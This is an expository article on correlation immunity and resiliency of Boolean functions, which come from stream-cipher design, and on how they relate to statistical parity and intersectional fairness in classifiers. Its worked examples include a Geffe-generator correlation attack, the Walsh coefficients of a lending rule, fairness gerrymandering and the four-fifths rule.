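# Correlation immunity and resiliency as fairness conditions for classifiers, and their limits when proxies remain

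## Decision rules, protected attributes and the cryptographic origin of the conditions

Correlation immunity and resiliency are properties of Boolean functions, which take a list of yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. A function is correlation immune of order m if its output is statistically independent of every set of at most m of its inputs, assuming the inputs behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. It is resilient of order m if it also returns yes for exactly half of all possible inputs. Siegenthaler (1984), in *Correlation-immunity of nonlinear combining functions for cryptographic applications*, introduced correlation immunity to protect a family of ciphers against eavesdroppers. Many automated decisions about people have the same form. A lender's model, for example, takes facts about an applicant and returns accept or reject. If one of those facts is the applicant's sex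 or race, a guarantee that the output is statistically independent of it may be a fairness guarantee, but this depends largely on the inputs behaving like independent fair coin tosses, which cipher designers can ensure and lenders cannot.

### A decision rule as a truth table

A decision rule is a function f that takes a person's features and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). When the features are answers to yes-or-no questions, a truth table with one row for each combination of answers describes the rule's behaviour completely, whether a committee wrote the rule or a computer learned it from past cases. With n features, the table has 2^n rows.

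Take a lender that asks three questions. Is the applicant self-employed (x1)? Is the applicant's income above some threshold (x2)? Is the applicant a man (x3)? Write +1 for yes and −1 for no. Suppose the lender fitted its rule to old decisions in which loan officers judged employees by their income but, with no payslips to go on, lent to self-employed men and turned self-employed women away. The learned rule then looks like this:

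| x1: self-employed | x2: high income | x3: man | f: decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |

When the two answers are coded as +1 and −1, their product x1x2 is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. Cryptographers usually code them as 0 and 1 and combine them by exclusive-or (XOR), which returns 0 for matching bits and 1 for differing ones. The two codings therefore carry the same information.

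### Groups and acceptance rates

A protected attribute is a characteristic that decisions are not supposed to depend on. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University list race, ethnicity, sex, religion, national origin and age as the grounds on which US law generally prohibits discrimination in employment, housing, lending and education. In the lender's table, the protected attribute is x3. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute. Stanford University's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* gives the example of ZIP code, which can stand in for race in a model that has no race column.

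A rule satisfies statistical parity if its acceptance rate is the same in every group that the protected attribute defines. The acceptance gap is the difference between two groups' rates. The lender's rule accepts men in three of their four rows of the table and women in one of theirs. If all eight rows are equally common, the acceptance rates are 75% and 25%, a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap between high and low incomes is also 50 points. The gap between the self-employed and employees is zero, since the rule accepts half of each group.

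Real applicants are not evenly distributed across the rows. Suppose that only one in ten men and one in ten women are self-employed, and that half of the employees of each sex earn above the threshold. The same table then gives acceptance rates of 55% for men and 45% for women, a gap of 10 points. An acceptance gap therefore depends on both the rule and the population distribution, which is how often each combination of features occurs among the people judged.

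Parity is also only one of several notions of fairness. The Carnegie Mellon University notes describe others, including equal error rates across groups and calibration. Calibration means that people with the same score are equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whatever their group. Correlation immunity cannot address either notion, because a truth table does not record whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

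### Uncorrelated and independent

Two random quantities X and Y are uncorrelated when the average of their product equals the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. Carnegie Mellon University's *Reminder No. 1* (2012) describes this as "the expectation of the product factors". Independence is a stronger condition. It requires P(X = x and Y = y) = P(X = x)·P(Y = y) for every pair of values, so learning one quantity doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Independent quantities are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can be dependent. For example, suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X². Then XY = X³ = X, so E[XY] and E[X]E[Y] are both zero. X and Y are therefore uncorrelated even though X determines Y, because correlation detects linear relationships and this one is U-shaped.

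Two binary variables with zero correlation are independent, whereas variables with more values can be uncorrelated and still dependent, as in a U-shaped relationship. With both variables coded as 0 and 1, let p be P(X = 1) and q be P(Y = 1). The product XY is 1 only when both variables are 1, so E[XY] is P(X = 1 and Y = 1), and zero correlation means that this probability equals pq. The other three cells of the two-by-two table follow by subtraction. For instance, P(X = 1 and Y = 0) is p − pq = p(1 − q). Each cell's probability is therefore the product of its marginal probabilities, so X and Y are independent. The same result holds if the variables are coded as −1 and 1, because this only shifts and rescales them.

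For a decision and a single binary protected attribute, zero correlation, independence and statistical parity are equivalent. The covariance E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] equals s(1 − s) times the acceptance gap, where s is the share of applicants in the first group. As long as both groups have members, the covariance is zero exactly when the acceptance gap is zero.

The equivalence fails for sets of variables. A second rule might accept men over forty and women under forty and reject everyone else. If the four combinations of sex and age group are equally common, this rule accepts half the men, half the women, half the older applicants and half the younger ones. The decision is uncorrelated with sex and with age, and so independent of each, but sex and age together determine it.

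For the decision to be independent of sex and age jointly, all four groups must have equal acceptance rates, which amounts to three equations. Two of these are zero correlation with sex and zero correlation with age. The third, zero correlation with the product of the two attributes, fails in this example because the decision matches that product perfectly. A set of k attributes needs 2^k − 1 such equations, one for the product of each nonempty subset. *A spectral characterization of correlation-immune combining functions* (Xiao and Massey, 1988) turned this fact into a test on the function's Walsh transform.

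### The correlation attack

Cryptographers encountered the same distinction between single inputs and sets of inputs while designing stream ciphers. A stream cipher encrypts a message by XORing each bit with one bit of a keystream, a long random-looking sequence that sender and receiver both compute from a short secret key. An eavesdropper who knows part of the message can XOR it with the ciphertext to recover that part of the keystream, so the cipher is safe only if the keystream does not reveal the key.

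The usual building block is the linear feedback shift register, a row of bits. At each step, the register outputs its leftmost bit, shifts the others one place to the left, and fills the empty place with the XOR of the bits at certain fixed positions. Its initial contents, which come from the secret key, determine its entire output. A single register is easy to predict because each new bit is a linear combination of earlier ones. Designers therefore ran several registers side by side and fed their outputs into a nonlinear Boolean function, whose output served as the keystream.

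The Geffe generator is the standard example. It comes from a 1973 magazine article, "How to protect data with ciphers that are really hard to break", which Siegenthaler cites. One of its three registers acts as a switch. When the switch emits 0, the generator outputs the second register's bit, and when it emits 1, the generator outputs the third's. Its truth table is the same as the lender's, with self-employment as the switch and income and sex as the two inputs it chooses between.

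Wagner (2008), in *Detection and Exploitation of Small Correlations in Stream Ciphers*, built a Geffe generator with a 17-bit register that switches between two others, of 21 and 23 bits. By some measures it is strong. The keystream repeats only after about 2^61 bits, and a single register would need 769 bits to reproduce it. A brute-force attacker would have to search about 2^61 combinations of initial contents.

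The truth table gives a much shorter route. The output agrees with the second register in all four rows where the switch selects that register and, by chance, in two of the other four. That is six rows of eight, or 75%, and the third register agrees with the output equally often. The switch agrees with the output in four rows of eight, the rate expected by chance.

So the attacker can work on one register and ignore the rest. For each of the roughly 2.1 million possible initial states of the 21-bit register, the attacker generates the sequence it would emit and counts the places where that sequence matches the keystream. A wrong state matches in about half of them and the right state in about three quarters. The 23-bit register takes another 8.4 million trials. Once both states are known, the attacker can check the switch's 131,071 possible states by exact comparison. The total is under 11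 million trials.

The attack needs enough keystream to distinguish a 75% match rate from a 50% one. Wagner ran it 100 times at each of several lengths. It returned the right answer in 6% of runs with 60 bits, 44% with 120, 94% with 160, and all of them with 300, after 41 seconds on an ordinary processor. Most runs with 60 bits failed because the right state matches in 45 places on average, and about 140 of the two million wrong states will match at least that well by chance.

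The weaker the correlation, the more keystream the attacker must collect. If the rate of agreement is ½ + ε, Wagner shows that the keystream needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. No amount is enough at ε = 0, so a cipher designer can defend against the attack by eliminating the correlation.

### Siegenthaler's condition

Siegenthaler (1985), in *Decrypting a Class of Stream Ciphers Using Ciphertext Only*, showed that correlation attacks can work even when the eavesdropper knows none of the message. He concluded that a generator's output should be uncorrelated with the sequences from its registers, which constrains the choice of combining function. In the 1984 paper, he had already measured a function's security by the smallest number of registers, m + 1, that an attacker must consider together, and called such a function correlation immune of order m.

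The Geffe generator's switch shows why the definition has to cover sets of inputs. The output is uncorrelated with the switch, but Wagner found that the switch agrees 75% of the time with the XOR of the output and the second register, so the switch register is still open to attack. The output is independent of the switch alone but depends on the switch and the second register together, much as the rule about sex and age was independent of each attribute but depended on both.

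Camion and Canteaut (1996), in *Generalization of Siegenthaler Inequality and Schnorr-Vaudenay Multipermutations*, define correlation immunity in a form that suits decisions about people. A function is correlation immune with respect to a set T of its inputs if fixing the inputs in T to any values leaves the distribution of the output unchanged when the remaining inputs are independent and uniformly distributed. Immunity of order m is immunity with respect to every T of at most m inputs. A cipher designer needs immunity with respect to all these sets because the attacker can choose which registers to attack. A lender with one protected attribute could in principle require immunity with respect to that attribute alone, without limiting how closely decisions follow income.

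The Geffe function fails at order 1. The XOR of all three registers reaches order 2, because fixing any two inputs still leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on the third. A correlation attacker would therefore have to guess all 61 bits at once. The XOR is still a poor combining function, because an XOR of linear registers is itself linear and so easy to predict.

The University of Bergen's wiki Boolean describes the stream cipher design with several registers and one combining function as problematic now, because resisting newer algebraic attacks requires functions that cannot have high correlation immunity. The survey *Combinatorial Designs and Cellular Automata* (2025) notes that correlation immunity is also used in masking, a defence against attackers who try to learn a chip's secrets from physical traces such as its power consumption.

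### Where the fair coins come from

Siegenthaler's condition assumes uniform inputs, meaning that every combination of input bits is equally likely. This is reasonable in a cipher because the designer arranges it. Wagner chose the feedback positions so that each register runs through every state except all zeros before it repeats. Over a full cycle the 21-bit register emits 1,048,576 ones and 1,048,575 zeros, as even a split as an odd total allows. The lengths of the three cycles share no common factor, so every combination of these register states occurs, and each row of the truth table applies to one eighth of the steps, to within a negligible error.

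A lender's applicants need not be spread evenly over the rows of the truth table. Income may differ between men and women, and ZIP code is correlated with race. Independence that holds over the truth table can then fail among the applicants. For example, if 70% of self-employed applicants are men, the lender's rule accepts 70% of the self-employed, compared with 50% under uniform inputs.

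## How the Walsh transform tests independence from small sets of inputs

With uniform inputs, anyone who has a rule's truth table can check correlation immunity by counting. To check order 2 for a rule with 20 inputs, they split the table into four groups for each of the 190 pairs of inputs, according to the pair's values, and check that all 760 groups have the same acceptance rate. The Walsh transform reduces this to checking that 210 numbers, one for each input and one for each pair, are all zero. Each nonzero number corresponds to an input or pair that causes the failure.

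### Walsh coefficients

For a set S of inputs, χ_S(x) is the product of the inputs in S. It is +1 if an even number of those inputs are −1, and −1 if an odd number are. For the empty set, χ_∅ is always 1. The Walsh coefficient c(S) is the average of f·χ_S over all 2^n rows of the truth table:

c(S) = (1/2^n) · Σ_x f(x)·χ_S(x)

Because f is 0 on rejected rows, each coefficient is the sum of χ_S over the accepted rows, divided by 2^n. The lender's rule accepts four rows: (−1, +1, −1), (−1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, +1) and (+1, +1, +1), where the entries are self-employment, income and sex. For the coefficient on sex, χ_S is x3, which is −1, +1, +1 and +1 in those rows. The total is 2, so c({3}) = 2/8 = 1/4.

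The coefficient c(∅) is the average of f itself, which is the acceptance rate. The coefficient on a single input is half of an acceptance gap. Half the rows have x_i = +1 and half have x_i = −1, so

c({i}) = ½·(acceptance rate when x_i = +1) − ½·(acceptance rate when x_i = −1)

and the gap is 2c({i}). For sex in the lender's rule this gives 50 percentage points, the same gap as a direct count of the rows.

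Larger sets work the same way, because χ_S is +1 on half the rows and −1 on the other half for every nonempty S. For a pair, 2c({i,j}) is the acceptance rate when the two inputs match minus the rate when they differ. The lender's rule has c({1,2}) = −1/4, because it accepts 25% of rows where the self-employment and income answers match and 75% of rows where they differ.

Together, the coefficients determine the rule. As O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, shows, every function of ±1 inputs has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of the products χ_S, and the weights are the coefficients:

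f(x) = Σ_S c(S)·χ_S(x)

Such an expression can be built from the accepted rows. For each accepted row a, the product of the factors (1 + a_i·x_i)/2 over all the inputs equals 1 on row a and 0 on every other row. Adding up these products for all accepted rows and multiplying out gives a weighted sum of χ_S terms. The weights must be c(S) because multiplying the whole sum by χ_S and averaging over the table removes everything except the weight on χ_S. Since x_i² = 1, χ_S·χ_T is the product of the inputs that belong to exactly one of S and T. If S and T differ, flipping one of those inputs reverses the product's sign, so the product averages to zero.

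For the lender the sum is

f = 1/2 + x2/4 + x3/4 − x1x2/4 + x1x3/4

For employees, x1 = −1 and the expression reduces to 1/2 + x2/2, which is 1 for high incomes and 0 for low ones. When x1 = +1, it reduces to 1/2 + x3/2, which is 1 for men and 0 for women.

### Group rates and the Xiao–Massey theorem

The same expansion gives the acceptance rate of any group that fixed values of some inputs define. Let S be a set of inputs and a a pattern of values for them. Among the rows where x_S = a,

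acceptance rate given x_S = a  =  Σ_{T⊆S} c(T)·χ_T(a)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set. The proof is to average the expansion of f over the rows in the group. If T lies inside S, χ_T has the same value, χ_T(a), in all of them. If T contains an input outside S, the rows of the group pair off by flipping that input, χ_T has opposite signs within each pair, and the term averages to zero. (The identity is a special case of what O'Donnell gives as the Poisson summation formula.)

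For self-employed women (x1 = +1, x3 = −1), the identity gives c(∅) + c({1}) − c({3}) − c({1,3}) = 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, which is correct because the lender rejects all of them.

A rule f is correlation immune of order m if the acceptance rate given x_S = a equals c(∅) for every set S of at most m inputs and every pattern a. It is m-resilient if it also has c(∅) = 1/2. Xiao and Massey proved that f is correlation immune of order m exactly when c(S) = 0 for every set S of 1 to m inputs.

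One direction follows directly from the identity. If all those coefficients are zero and S is any set of at most m inputs, every term except c(∅) vanishes, so every group that S defines has acceptance rate c(∅).

For the converse, suppose f is correlation immune of order m and let S contain between 1 and m inputs. Multiplying both sides of the identity by χ_S(a) and averaging over all patterns a leaves only c(S) on the right, by the argument that determined the weights in the expansion. On the left, the acceptance rate is c(∅) for every pattern, so the average is c(∅) times the average of χ_S, which is zero. Hence c(S) = 0.

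The argument also works for a single set of inputs. Independence from a set S of k inputs requires c(T) = 0 for every nonempty subset T of S, not just for S itself, which gives 2^k − 1 equations. In the lender's rule, c({2,3}) = 0, yet the lender accepts every man with a high income and no woman with a low income, because c({2}) and c({3}) are both 1/4.

Feng (2021), in *On the significance and function of the Xiao-Massey theorem*, credits Xiao and Massey with being the first to characterise correlation immunity by Walsh coefficients, and with opening a new direction in stream cipher research. Brynielsson (1989), in *A short proof of the Xiao-Massey lemma*, gives a shorter proof that also suggested generalisations. Potapov (2026), in *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography*, proves a version for inputs that each have q possible values, for any q. The products χ_S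 then take complex values instead of +1 and −1.

In the cryptographic literature, many authors instead apply the transform to (−1)^f, which is −1 for accept and +1 for reject. This turns c(S) into −2c(S) for nonempty sets and c(∅) into 1 − 2c(∅). The zeros on nonempty sets remain, and a balanced rule now also has a zero on the empty set. Resiliency of order m then becomes the single condition that the transform is zero on every set of at most m inputs, which is how the wiki Boolean states it. Some authors also leave out the division by 2^n, which does not affect which values are zero.

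### Computing the coefficients

For a moderate number of inputs n, the fast Walsh transform computes all 2^n coefficients together. For each input in turn, it pairs the table entries that differ only in that input and replaces each pair with its sum and difference. After n passes, dividing every entry by 2^n gives the coefficients. For 20 inputs, this takes only about 21 million additions and subtractions.

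A learned rule with 50 yes-or-no features has more than 10^15 rows, too many to list. But each coefficient is an average, so an auditor can estimate it by running the rule on randomly chosen rows. O'Donnell shows that the number of rows needed for a given accuracy ε grows in proportion to 1/ε² and does not depend on the number of inputs. The same rows can be used for every coefficient. Testing order 2 with 50 inputs requires estimating 1,275 coefficients. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 217,000 random rows are enough to estimate all of them to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This corresponds to an error of at most 2 percentage points in the estimated acceptance gaps. The auditor can conclude from such a sample that the coefficients are small, but not that they are exactly zero, which the theorem requires.

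### Three rules on three inputs

With three inputs the whole calculation fits on a page. The majority rule accepts when at least two of the three inputs are +1. The all-equal rule accepts when the three inputs are the same. The parity rule accepts when their product is +1, which happens when one or three of them are +1. Their expansions are:

- Majority: 1/2 + (x1 + x2 + x3)/4 − x1x2x3/4
- All equal: (1 + x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3)/4
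- Parity: 1/2 + x1x2x3/2

O'Donnell writes the majority rule with outputs of +1 and −1 as (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2. Halving that and adding 1/2 gives the version here. All three rules treat their inputs alike, so within each rule the single inputs have equal coefficients, and so do the pairs.

| Rule | c(∅) | each single input | each pair | c({1,2,3}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
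| All equal | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Parity | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The group rates follow from the identity:

| Group | Majority | All equal | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| One chosen input is +1 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| One chosen input is −1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Two chosen inputs are both +1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Two chosen inputs differ | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Two chosen inputs are both −1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

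Majority fails at order 1, with a gap of 50 points on every input. It is balanced, so a rule can accept exactly half of all rows and still be far from correlation immune. Its pair coefficients are zero even though the four groups that a pair defines have different acceptance rates. A zero pair coefficient means that the effects of the two inputs add, so switching one input from −1 to +1 raises the acceptance rate by 50 points whatever the value of the other.

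The all-equal rule passes at order 1, since the acceptance rate is 25% in every group defined by a single input. It fails at order 2, because its decisions depend on whether two inputs match. It is also not resilient, because it accepts only a quarter of the rows, not the half that resiliency requires.

Parity, like the XOR of three registers, passes at order 2 and is balanced, so it is 2-resilient. It fails at order 3 because the three inputs together determine the decision. Potapov notes that parity on n inputs has order n − 1, and only a rule that accepts everyone or rejects everyone can do better.

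These results are also visible on a cube with the eight rows at its corners. Fixing one input selects the four corners of a face, and fixing two selects the ends of an edge. Potapov uses these faces and edges to define correlation immunity. A rule has order 1 if all six faces contain the same number of accepted corners, and order 2 if all twelve edges do. The all-equal rule accepts two opposite corners, so each face contains one of them, but some edges contain one and others none. Parity accepts four corners, no two adjacent, so each face contains two and each edge contains one.

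Canfield, Greenhill and colleagues (2009) mention a physical interpretation of order 1 in *Asymptotic enumeration of correlation-immune boolean functions*. A rule has order 1 exactly when equal weights placed on its accepted corners have their centre of mass at the centre of the cube. For majority, the centre of mass is at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), well towards the corner where all inputs are +1.

In all three rules, the squares of the coefficients add up to the acceptance rate, as Parseval's theorem requires for a function whose values are 0 and 1. For majority, 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/16 = 1/2. If the acceptance rate is p, the coefficient on the empty set is also p, so the squares on the nonempty sets add up to p − p², or p(1 − p). This total is positive unless the rule accepts everyone or no one, so a designer who forces the coefficients on small sets to zero can only move the total to larger sets. In parity,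 the entire total of 1/4 is on the set of all three inputs.

### Orthogonal arrays

The theorem has a counterpart that involves no transform. The accepted combinations of inputs can be listed as the rows of a table, with one column for each input. The table is an orthogonal array of strength m if, in any m columns, each of the 2^m possible patterns appears equally often. A rule is correlation immune of order m exactly when its accepted combinations form such an array. Camion and Canteaut describe this as a mere translation of the definition from probabilities into counts. In the full truth table, every pattern on m chosen inputs occurs 2^(n−m) times. Equal acceptance rates across patterns therefore mean equal numbers of accepted rows, and the rejected rows also form an orthogonal array of strength m.

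The accepted rows of the parity rule are:

| x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two columns contain each of the four patterns once, so the strength is 2. The all-equal rule accepts (+1, +1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1). Each column has one +1 and one −1, but no two columns contain the patterns (+1, −1) or (−1, +1), so the strength is 1. For the majority rule, every column has three +1s and one −1.

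If each of the 2^m patterns appears q times in the array of accepted rows, the array has 2^m·q rows, so the number of accepted rows must be a multiple of 2^m. A rule that accepts three rows out of eight therefore cannot have order 1 or higher, whichever three they are.

Statisticians use orthogonal arrays to plan experiments. Potapov describes a program with so many settings that testing every combination would take too long, but testing every combination of any few settings may be enough. One array in the book has eight rows, seven columns and strength 2. If each row is a test run and each column is an on-off setting, the eight runs cover all four combinations of every pair of settings, twice each. Testing every combination of all seven settings would take 128 runs.

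Orthogonal arrays can also yield correlation-immune functions. *Combinatorial Designs and Cellular Automata* reports that Mariot and Manzoni built such arrays from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update by the same local rule, and obtained functions with correlation immunity of order at least 2. When they searched every family of three such automata with local rules spanning four or five cells, all the resulting functions had order at least 3.

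Potapov's array of seven columns also works as a decision rule. Suppose a lender asks seven yes-or-no questions and accepts only the eight combinations of answers in the array. The acceptance rate is 8/128, or 6.25%, both overall and in every group defined by one or two answers. But in all eight rows, an odd number of the first three answers are yes. The lender therefore accepts 12.5% of applicants with an odd number of yeses among those three answers and none of the rest. The coefficient on that set of three inputs is 1/16, as large as c(∅), but a test at order 2 does not include it.

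## Reading the condition as a requirement of equal acceptance rates

With uniform inputs, correlation immunity of order 1 is statistical parity on each attribute alone. Order 2 adds parity across the four groups, such as self-employed women, that each pair of attributes defines, and order m means parity across every intersection of up to m attributes.

Correlation immunity and statistical parity come from separate literatures, but they are equivalent when the inputs are uniform. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) allow the protected attribute in statistical parity to be a list of attributes. If the list is a set of uniform inputs, parity across its combinations of values is the same as immunity with respect to that set. When the inputs are not uniform, a rule can satisfy one condition and fail the other.

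### Protected inputs and legitimate ones

Correlation immunity of order m covers every input, including those a lender has good reason to use, such as income. Consider a rule that accepts everyone with a high income and nobody else. With uniform inputs, it accepts 50% of men and 50% of women, but it fails at order 1 because the acceptance rates for high and low incomes differ by 100 percentage points.

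A condition restricted to the protected inputs suits the lender better. If P is the set of protected inputs, the condition requires that c(T) = 0 for every nonempty subset T of P. This is Camion and Canteaut's immunity with respect to a set, applied to P. It does not limit the coefficient for income or for any other set that contains an unprotected input.

The restricted condition is enough for equal acceptance rates. The acceptance rate of any group defined by protected inputs is a sum of c(∅) and coefficients on subsets of P, so changing the coefficient on income does not affect the rates for men, women or any intersection of sex with another protected attribute. For a rule with 20 inputs, three of them protected, the full condition at order 3 has 1,350 equations, of which only seven affect the protected groups' rates.

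The full condition can also be too weak. At order 1 it prevents decisions from correlating with income, yet it allows a rule to treat black women and white women in opposite ways. To cover every intersection of three protected attributes, a lender would need order 3, and could then no longer favour applicants with a high income, a steady job and a clean repayment history over applicants with none of these.

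Fairness researchers likewise apply parity only to protected attributes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, divide each person's features into protected and unprotected ones and define groups by the protected ones. They point out that no imperfect classifier can be fair to every possible group, because it is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Parity cannot hold for every group either, since the set of rejected applicants always has an acceptance rate of zero. Someone must therefore decide which attributes count, and that decision has to be made on grounds other than mathematics.

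The full condition does not reliably guard against proxies. When inputs are uniform, there are no proxies to guard against, because no feature carries information about another. Data on real applicants may contain many proxies, and then even the full condition's equations no longer guarantee parity.

### Balance and the overall acceptance rate

Resiliency also requires that c(∅) = 1/2, so the rule accepts exactly half of all rows. Cipher designers need this because a keystream with more ones than zeros would let an eavesdropper guess message bits correctly more than half the time.

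Statistical parity requires every group to have the same acceptance rate but does not restrict what that rate is. A university with places for a tenth of its applicants can satisfy parity exactly by accepting 10% of every group, although no resilient rule accepts so few.

The restricted condition barely limits the acceptance rate. With k protected inputs, the only constraint on the rate is that the number of accepted rows must be a multiple of 2^k, as for orthogonal arrays. With 20 inputs, three of them protected, consecutive possible rates are less than a thousandth of a percentage point apart.

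A balanced rule can accept more or less than half of the actual applicants. The lender's rule from the first section is balanced over its truth table. Suppose that one applicant in ten is self-employed, half of the self-employed are men, and a fifth of employees have high incomes. The lender then accepts 18% of all applicants as high-earning employees and 5% as self-employed men, for a total of 23%.

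### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns and colleagues' best-known example involves race and sex. They imagine a population in which both attributes are binary, independent and evenly split, and a classifier that accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. The acceptance rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
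| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Like the earlier rule about sex and age, this one has no gap in acceptance rates on either attribute alone, but each of the four groups defined by both race and sex has a rate of either 0% or 100%. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one side.

The classifier is the XOR of race, coded 1 for black and 0 for white, and sex, coded 1 for women and 0 for men. It accepts exactly when the two bits differ. In the ±1 coding, its coefficients on race and on sex are zero, and its coefficient on the pair has size 1/2, the largest possible. The classifier is therefore 1-resilient, but fails at order 2 and fails the restricted condition.

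Nobody is likely to write such a rule deliberately, but Kearns and colleagues stress that gerrymandering can happen by accident. In their experiments, standard machine learning methods applied to real datasets produced similar violations, in which outcomes differed between subgroups but looked similar across the broad groups. Constraining a learning algorithm only on race and on sex separately does not prevent these violations.

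### Parity for many subgroups

Kearns and colleagues respond with a definition that covers a large collection of groups at once. For each group g, let α be its share of the population, and let β be the absolute difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. A rule satisfies statistical parity subgroup fairness at level γ if

α·β ≤ γ for every group g in the collection.

The collection might contain every group defined by a combination of protected attributes, or every group that a weighted score of those attributes can separate from the rest.

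The product has a simple meaning. Multiplying out gives

α·β = |P(accept and in g) − P(accept)·P(in g)|

which is the absolute covariance between the decision and membership of the group. At γ = 0, the decision is uncorrelated with membership of every group in the collection. If the inputs are uniform and the collection contains every combination of values of the protected inputs, this is exactly the restricted condition. For positive γ, it is a tolerance for near misses.

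The tolerance is larger for smaller groups. With γ = 0.01 and uniform inputs, a group defined by one attribute makes up half the population, so its rate may differ from the overall rate by at most 2 percentage points. A group defined by three attributes makes up an eighth of the population and may differ by 8 points. A group defined by seven attributes makes up 1/128, and even a difference of 100 points, multiplied by that share, gives only 0.0078, which is below γ, so the definition does not protect that group. Kearns and colleagues include α because no sample of realistic size allows accurate estimates for very small groups. Correlation immunity gives every group the same exact guarantee, but an auditor who has only a sample of decisions cannot confirm it.

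The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues cite Facebook's policy on hate speech, as ProPublica reported it in 2017, which protected any group defined by a combination of listed attributes. They list eight attributes, including race, sex, religious affiliation and national origin. If each had only two values, the combinations would define 6,560 groups, because each attribute could take either value or be left out. In Walsh terms, parity for all these groups requires 255 equations, one for each nonempty subset of the eight attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation in such a collection of groups is computationally hard in the worst case.

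More recent work extends intersectional parity to attributes with more than two values. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) requires predictions to be independent of all protected attributes jointly. By the law of total probability, this implies independence from each attribute and from every smaller combination.

Lee and colleagues' main illustration uses COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Without a fairness intervention, average predicted rates differed substantially by gender and by ethnicity. They then penalised the model for any dependence on whether a defendant was Caucasian. This reduced the gap between Caucasian and other defendants, but left disparities between men and women and among the ethnic groups in the non-Caucasian category. When they penalised dependence on gender and detailed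 ethnicity together, the predicted rates became similar in all the intersectional groups, but the model lost some accuracy.

Splitting applicants into two groups can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender accepts 40% of Caucasian applicants, 20% of African-American applicants and 60% of Hispanic applicants, and that the last two groups are equally large. The acceptance rate for the last two groups combined is also 40%, so comparing Caucasian with non-Caucasian applicants shows no gap.

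Lee and colleagues also criticise methods that penalise correlation with each protected attribute, because correlation captures only pairwise associations. Such a method would not penalise the classifier that accepts black men and white women. They instead use distance covariance, which also detects nonlinear dependence, and apply it to the protected attributes jointly.

The Boolean definition of correlation immunity does not directly cover attributes with more than two values. Lee and colleagues code a category such as ethnicity as a row of indicators, exactly one of which is 1. These indicators cannot be independent, because a 1 in one position forces zeros in all the others. Potapov's version of the Xiao–Massey theorem, for inputs with q possible values, fits better, but it still assumes that all q values are equally common.

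### The four-fifths rule

Few real decision rules will have coefficients of exactly zero, so an auditor needs a way to judge those that are close. The best-known standard in US employment practice is the four-fifths rule, under which enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. A lender can use the same arithmetic.

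With two equally large groups, the rule becomes a bound on a Walsh coefficient. The two groups' acceptance rates are c(∅) + |c({i})| and c(∅) − |c({i})|. The lower rate is at least four fifths of the higher one when

5·(c(∅) − |c({i})|) ≥ 4·(c(∅) + |c({i})|)

which simplifies to |c({i})| ≤ c(∅)/9. The acceptance gap, which is twice the coefficient, can therefore be at most two ninths of the overall acceptance rate.

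| Overall acceptance rate | Largest gap allowed | The two groups' rates |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2 points | 10% and 8% |
| 45% | 10 points | 50% and 40% |
| 90% | 20 points | 100% and 80% |

The four-fifths rule permits a larger gap between two groups' acceptance rates when the overall rate is higher. If the groups are equally large and the overall rate is above 90%, a classifier always passes, because the higher rate can't exceed 100% and the lower one must therefore be above 80%. For example, a lender could turn down a sixth of women and no men and still pass.

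The lender's rule has c({3}) = 1/4, far above the limit of 1/18 for a balanced rule, and accepts women at one third of the rate for men. But in the population where only one applicant in ten is self-employed, the same truth table gives acceptance rates of 45% and 55%, a ratio of 82%, so the lender passes.

Small gaps on separate attributes can also add up. Suppose a rule accepts 55% of white men, 45% of white women, 45% of black men and 35% of black women, and the four groups are equally large. The rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, and 50% for white and 40% for black applicants, so the lower rate is four fifths of the higher in both comparisons. Black women's rate, however, is only 64% of white men's. The coefficient on the pair is zero, so this shortfall comes entirely from the two single coefficients. Bounding each coefficient separately therefore protects less than applying the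 same bound to every intersection.

### The rule's legal standing

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination, and concern disparate impact, where a practice affects groups unequally whether or not the employer intended it to. An employer that fails the four-fifths comparison has not necessarily broken the law, since it can still show that its procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

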